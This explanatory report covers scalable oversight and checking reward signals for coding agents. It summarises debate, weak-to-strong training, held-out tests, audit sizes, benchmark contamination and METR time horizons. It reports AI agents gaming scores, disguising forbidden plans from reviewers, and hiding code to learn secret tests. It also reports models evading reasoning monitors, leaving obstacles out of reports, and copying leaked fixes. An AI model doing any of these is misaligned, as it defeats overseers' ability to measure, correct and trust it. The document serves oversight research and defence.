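Task decomposition breaks work into pieces that the judge can assess separately, then combines the verdicts. A reviewer judging a patch might ask whether it handles empty input, whether it changes any stored data, and whether all the code that calls the changed function still works. Other models can help with each question, and the reviewer can split any question that is still too hard.

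A judge's mistakes add up when it checks work piece by piece. If it is right about each piece 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about all of 100 pieces only 37% of the time. A fault can also lie between pieces. For example, one file may record times in local time while another reads them as universal time, and each file looks correct when reviewed alone.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested a different kind of splitting, which divides the difference in ability and not the task. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They modelled each stage as a game between an overseer and a system trying to evade it, and rated both with Elo scores, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

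$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where *E*<sub>G</sub> is the overseer's rating at the game and *E*<sub>H</sub> is the system's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and if it is 400 points behind it wins about 9% of the time.

Suppose the system is 500 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, but the game favours the overseer by 200 points, so the system leads by only 300 in the game. Suppose too that each extra point of general ability adds a point to the rating in either role. One stage then succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each stage is easier still, but all three must succeed, and the chance of that falls to 16%. If the game did not favour the overseer, a single stage would be best, at about 5%.

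Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. From these lines they estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the system was 400 points ahead in general ability and the number of stages was the best possible:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Find the right answer from two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
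| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code is the task most like reviewing a coding agent. Models' results improved much more with general ability when they were hiding faults than when they were looking for them. But stronger models did better at the hiding task mainly because more of their faults worked. Among faults that worked, those from stronger models were no better hidden. The programs were also short, and the faults were often easy for people to see, so these results may not apply to a large project where a fault can span several files.

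### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Each model is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate works if the judge is easier to convince of a true claim than of a false one.

In Engels and colleagues' experiment, debate had a success rate of 51.7%, much higher than the other games. But a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so some of debate's lead may come from guessing rather than from anything the judge learned. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had no greater success against them. On another set, ability made little difference in either role.

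The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, in which an error is hard to locate. Suppose it defends a faulty patch with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest debater has found an input on which the patch fails, it can show the judge that input. But if it has only good general reasons to doubt the patch, it may be unable to say which step is wrong, and the judge sees a detailed argument on one side and an unsupported objection on the other. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed the conditions under which debate-style methods still work despite such arguments. Real software disputes may not meet those conditions.

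Debate also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

### Learning from a weaker judge's labels

Critics, debate and decomposition are meant to improve the judge, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation uses a judge that is less capable than the system. Developers train the strong model on the weak judge's labels and hope that it learns the intended task without copying the judge's mistakes. This is possible because the strong model may already be able to recognise good work, so the labels only have to indicate what to look for.

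Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, and a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, the PGR is 0.75. The 23% in the critic experiment is a PGR of 0.23.

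Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the same problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after about 800 combined hours of work that cost roughly $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each of the teacher's labels as an unreliable measurement. Suppose the strong model initially gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on answers of this kind. By Bayes's rule, A still has a 61% chance of being better, so the training label stays closer to A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, that chance would fall to 21%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability for different kinds of example, trains the student on the corrected labels, and uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates.

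The method fails when the strong model's own opinion is weak or wrong. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that they had not elicited them well. If the teacher and the student made the same mistake, the method would reinforce it, much as majority voting does.

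The agents also found ways to score well without learning from the teacher. On mathematics, they used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On code, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and identified which groups were usually correct. The researchers could recognise these shortcuts partly because they had the correct labels and understood the task. With a system more capable than its judges, nobody would have the labels needed to calculate the PGR, so a failed method might look as good as a successful one.

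### When AI agents design the training

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had a broader task. They developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on several public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

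The best method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

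The experiment closest to this section's problem used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a behavioural audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model better at recognising evaluations. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable system.

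Automatic checks made the main experiment possible, but they could miss moderate damage. Chen and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions to check that a method had not harmed their other abilities. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method passed, because the tests were too small to justify rejecting a method for a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points.

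Chen and colleagues also used Opus 4.8 to review the agents' actions and reasoning for cheating. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved confirmed cheating. But the reviewer was the same model as the agents, and the count leaves out any cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued reward more strongly might manipulate the evaluation itself.

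## Checking a signal in use and deciding when to replace it

To tell whether a signal still works, developers need evidence beyond its scores and the cheating that reviewers catch. They need it repeatedly throughout training.

### A second measure kept out of training

A held-out measure tests the same work as the reward but plays no part in training. For a coding agent, engineers could write 400 bug-fixing problems and keep both the problems and their tests private. Suppose three successive versions of the agent get these results:

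| Version | Passes on training tasks | Passes on private problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% |
| 3 | 88% | 58% |

Version 2 is better than version 1 on both the training tasks and the private ones. The gap between the two scores grew from 5 points to 9, which alone is not a concern, because training usually helps most on the tasks it uses. Version 3 gained another 13 points on the training tasks but lost 8 on the private ones. With 400 problems, chance would produce a difference of 7 points or more only about one time in twenty, so version 3 is probably worse. The developers should go back to version 2 and read version 3's patches to find out what it learned.

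A held-out measure helps only if it can detect faults that the reward misses. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o failed to detect the sycophancy. Private problems would have a similar weakness if the same script generated both their tests and the training tests.

### How a check loses its independence

Suppose the developers never train on the private problems but use them to choose which of 20 saved versions, or checkpoints, to release. If all 20 would pass 60% of such problems in the long run, luck moves each score by about 2.4 points. If that luck is independent across checkpoints, the best of the 20 will score about 64.6% on average. The developers would then report an improvement of nearly 5 points that was due only to luck.

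Testing the chosen checkpoint on new problems would correct that figure, but not a bias in the selection itself. Some checkpoints may have learned to handle only the unusual inputs that engineers tend to test. Picking the highest score favours those checkpoints, just as best-of-*n* sampling favours answers that exploit a reward model. If the next round of training starts from the chosen checkpoint, this behaviour carries over.

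Picking one of 20 checkpoints can reveal at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the private problems, but 50 such choices can reveal up to 216 bits. Developers also leak information when they see a bad result and adjust the reward until the result improves. Keeping a check out of the training algorithm therefore slows the check's loss of validity but doesn't prevent it. Developers can slow the loss further by tuning on one set of problems, keeping another unused until release, and replacing that second set after a few uses.

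Monitoring for misconduct can lose its value in the same way. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reported that this OpenAI model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. METR might be more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because repeated training could have taught them to evade the monitoring. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to system card excerpts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This fits METR's concern, but it does not show what caused the change.

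### How many attempts to audit

In a random audit, an expert examines attempts chosen by chance, whatever they scored. If a share *q* of attempts involve gaming and the expert recognises a share *s* of those cases, the chance of finding at least one in *n* audits is

$$1 - (1 - qs)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the developers need this many audits:

| Attempts that involve gaming | Auditor recognises every case | Auditor recognises half |
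|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the developers plan for a perfect auditor but the real one misses half the cases of gaming, 299 audits give only a 78% chance of finding gaming that occurs at a rate of 1%. If those audits find none, that is good evidence only against gaming rates above about 2%.

Developers can estimate what an auditor misses by planting known cases of gaming in the sample. An auditor who finds 10 of 20 probably recognises about half, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Planted cases also cover only tricks that somebody already knows.

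Random sampling is a slow way to find gaming that occurs in only one kind of work. Suppose the agent games half of all database repairs, which are 2% of its tasks. The overall rate is 1%, so a perfect auditor needs 299 random audits for a 95% chance of finding a case. Five audits of database repairs would give a 97% chance. Developers should sample unusual kinds of task separately and keep the random sample for problems they did not expect.

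Audits of this size can find gaming but can't track changes in its rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, developers would need about 2,300 audits before the rise and 2,300 after. An AI critic could read that many patches, but it may share the agent's blind spots.

### Behaviour that the signal does not score

Cursor noticed Composer's excess questions by tracking how often the model edited code, which the reward did not score. Developers of a coding agent could also track how many files it changes, how often it connects to the internet, how often its code catches an error and ignores it, and how often it admits that a fix may not work. According to OpenAI's system card, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A test suite would not detect this, because the code can be the same whether or not the agent mentions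 the obstacle.

A change in one of these measures is a reason to read some examples, but not proof that anything is wrong. A team that tracks 50 measures and investigates any change that would occur by chance one time in twenty can expect two or three false alarms per release. If the team adds each measure to the reward, the agent will learn to satisfy it, and the team will need a different measure to monitor.

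### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, developers give a small share of users the new version while the others keep the old one. They extend the release only if the new version does well. Otherwise, they restore the old version, which is called a rollback.

Suppose developers revert 20% of the old version's fixes within four weeks. The team assigns 1,200 fixes to each version at random and will roll back if the new version's revert rate is more than 3 percentage points higher. If the new version's true revert rate is 5 points higher, the team will roll back about 88% of the time. If the true rates are equal, it will still roll back about 3% of the time. The team must wait four weeks after the last fix before comparing the rates.

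Restoring the old model does not remove the new version's patches from customers' projects. The team therefore needs a record of which version wrote each patch. It should also remove the bad version's attempts from the training data, because the next version could learn the same behavior from them.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and the change counts as a fix if it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark to filter out faulty ones, with three experts on each problem. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

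OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function named get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for.

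The engineers audited only hard problems, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. Leaked answers were raising the scores, while the tests were rejecting some correct patches. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

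CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the safety organisation's public dashboard would also switch to the new benchmark. Within five months, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on all the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By OpenAI's estimate, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

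Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models could also look up answers. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a Cursor audit in which 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful attempts had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop is much smaller than the share of looked-up answers, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without looking them up. Counting the lookups alone would not have shown this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes.

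OpenAI's second audit also shows how much reviewers can miss. A filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of them as broken, while engineers reviewing them separately classed 249 as broken. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Part of this difference may come from how each group classified faults, but if the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of these cases.

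The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If engineers had checked 100 of them at random and found no faults, they could have been 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 445, or about 13 tasks, were broken.

SWE-Bench Pro had longer tasks and covered more programming languages than the benchmark it replaced, but both took their problems and tests from the history of software projects. Programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI audited the new benchmark's tests only after recommending it. Before switching to a new signal, developers should give it the same audit that exposed the old one's flaws.

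### One model, 11 hours or 270

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. In one attempt, the model hid code in a submission to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

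| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and succeeds by cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. None of these figures measures how often the model would have succeeded honestly, because nobody knows what it would have done in those four attempts without cheating. To find out, an evaluator has to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

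METR considered none of its three estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The measure had been getting weaker for months. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, so a few results could change the estimate substantially.

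In March 2026, METR warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Developers can check their own signals for this sensitivity by scoring two versions of an agent under several reasonable rules. If different rules favour different versions, they should stop using the score to choose between them.

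A measure can become unreliable for one purpose and remain useful for another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with difficulty, which would arise if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled.

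METR has replaced its tasks in stages. When it introduced a new set in January, it kept the old estimates for early models it had not retested. The combined trend had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

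Results from real work also differ from those on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Because of this gap, a developer should not use a benchmark horizon to decide how long an agent can work without supervision. The gap does not prove that either measure is wrong, since the tasks and scoring differ.

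### A design for the coding agent

Suppose a company wants to keep training its coding agent after release. It could combine these checks as follows.

The early signal is 1 if a patch passes both the project's original tests and a second set that the agent cannot read, and 0 otherwise. The grader restores the test files before running them, and the agent has no access to the version history or the web. If the agent tries to alter the tests or logs, its attempt scores 0 and stays in the training data, so it cannot avoid a bad score by getting the attempt discarded.

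**Delayed outcome.** The company records which fixes developers revert within four weeks, in a system the agent cannot edit. For 80% of projects, engineers study the reverted fixes and write new tests for the faults they find. They exclude the other 20% from this work and use them only to compare versions. The company also keeps 400 private problems for release decisions and replaces a quarter of them after each release.

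**Audit sample.** For each version, engineers examine 600 random attempts without seeing the scores, plus 20 planted cases and a separate sample of unusual tasks. If 1% of attempts involve gaming and the engineers recognise half of those cases, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the random sample. Each attempt takes half an hour to examine, so the random sample takes 300 hours. If only 0.1% of attempts involved gaming, the same chance of finding a case would require about 3,000 hours. The company therefore accepts that it may miss rarer gaming, and it restricts the agent's access where a single case could do serious damage.

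**Conditions for revision.** The company sets these before training starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A second engineer confirms a case of gaming | Stop training on that kind of task, close the loophole and search earlier attempts for the same trick |
| The private score is 7 points or more below the released version's | Keep the released version and investigate |
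| The revert rate is more than 3 points above the old version's | Roll back |
| More than half of training groups get identical scores | Add harder bugs, or a finer score if the patches really differ |
| Auditors recognise fewer than half of the planted cases | Do not count the audit as clean; retrain the auditors and repeat it |

Before resuming training with a revised reward, engineers test it on saved examples of real fixes, useless patches and every trick they have found. They then restart from a version of the model that had not learned the latest trick.

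The head of evaluation controls the private problems and can stop a release or order a rollback without the training team's consent. This person's pay should not depend on the agent's scores or the release date. They should be able to act on judgement as well as thresholds, since expert testers can notice problems that don't show up in the numbers, as some did with GPT-4o.

The decision to replace a measure needs the same protection, because the people who withdraw it may benefit from doing so. The Decoder noted that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better, which would give OpenAI a strategic reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its evidence, so others could check at least part of its case for dropping the benchmark.

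A company can also restrict what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the review, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A contract with an outside evaluator should therefore let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the company's approval and limit the company's review to confidential details.
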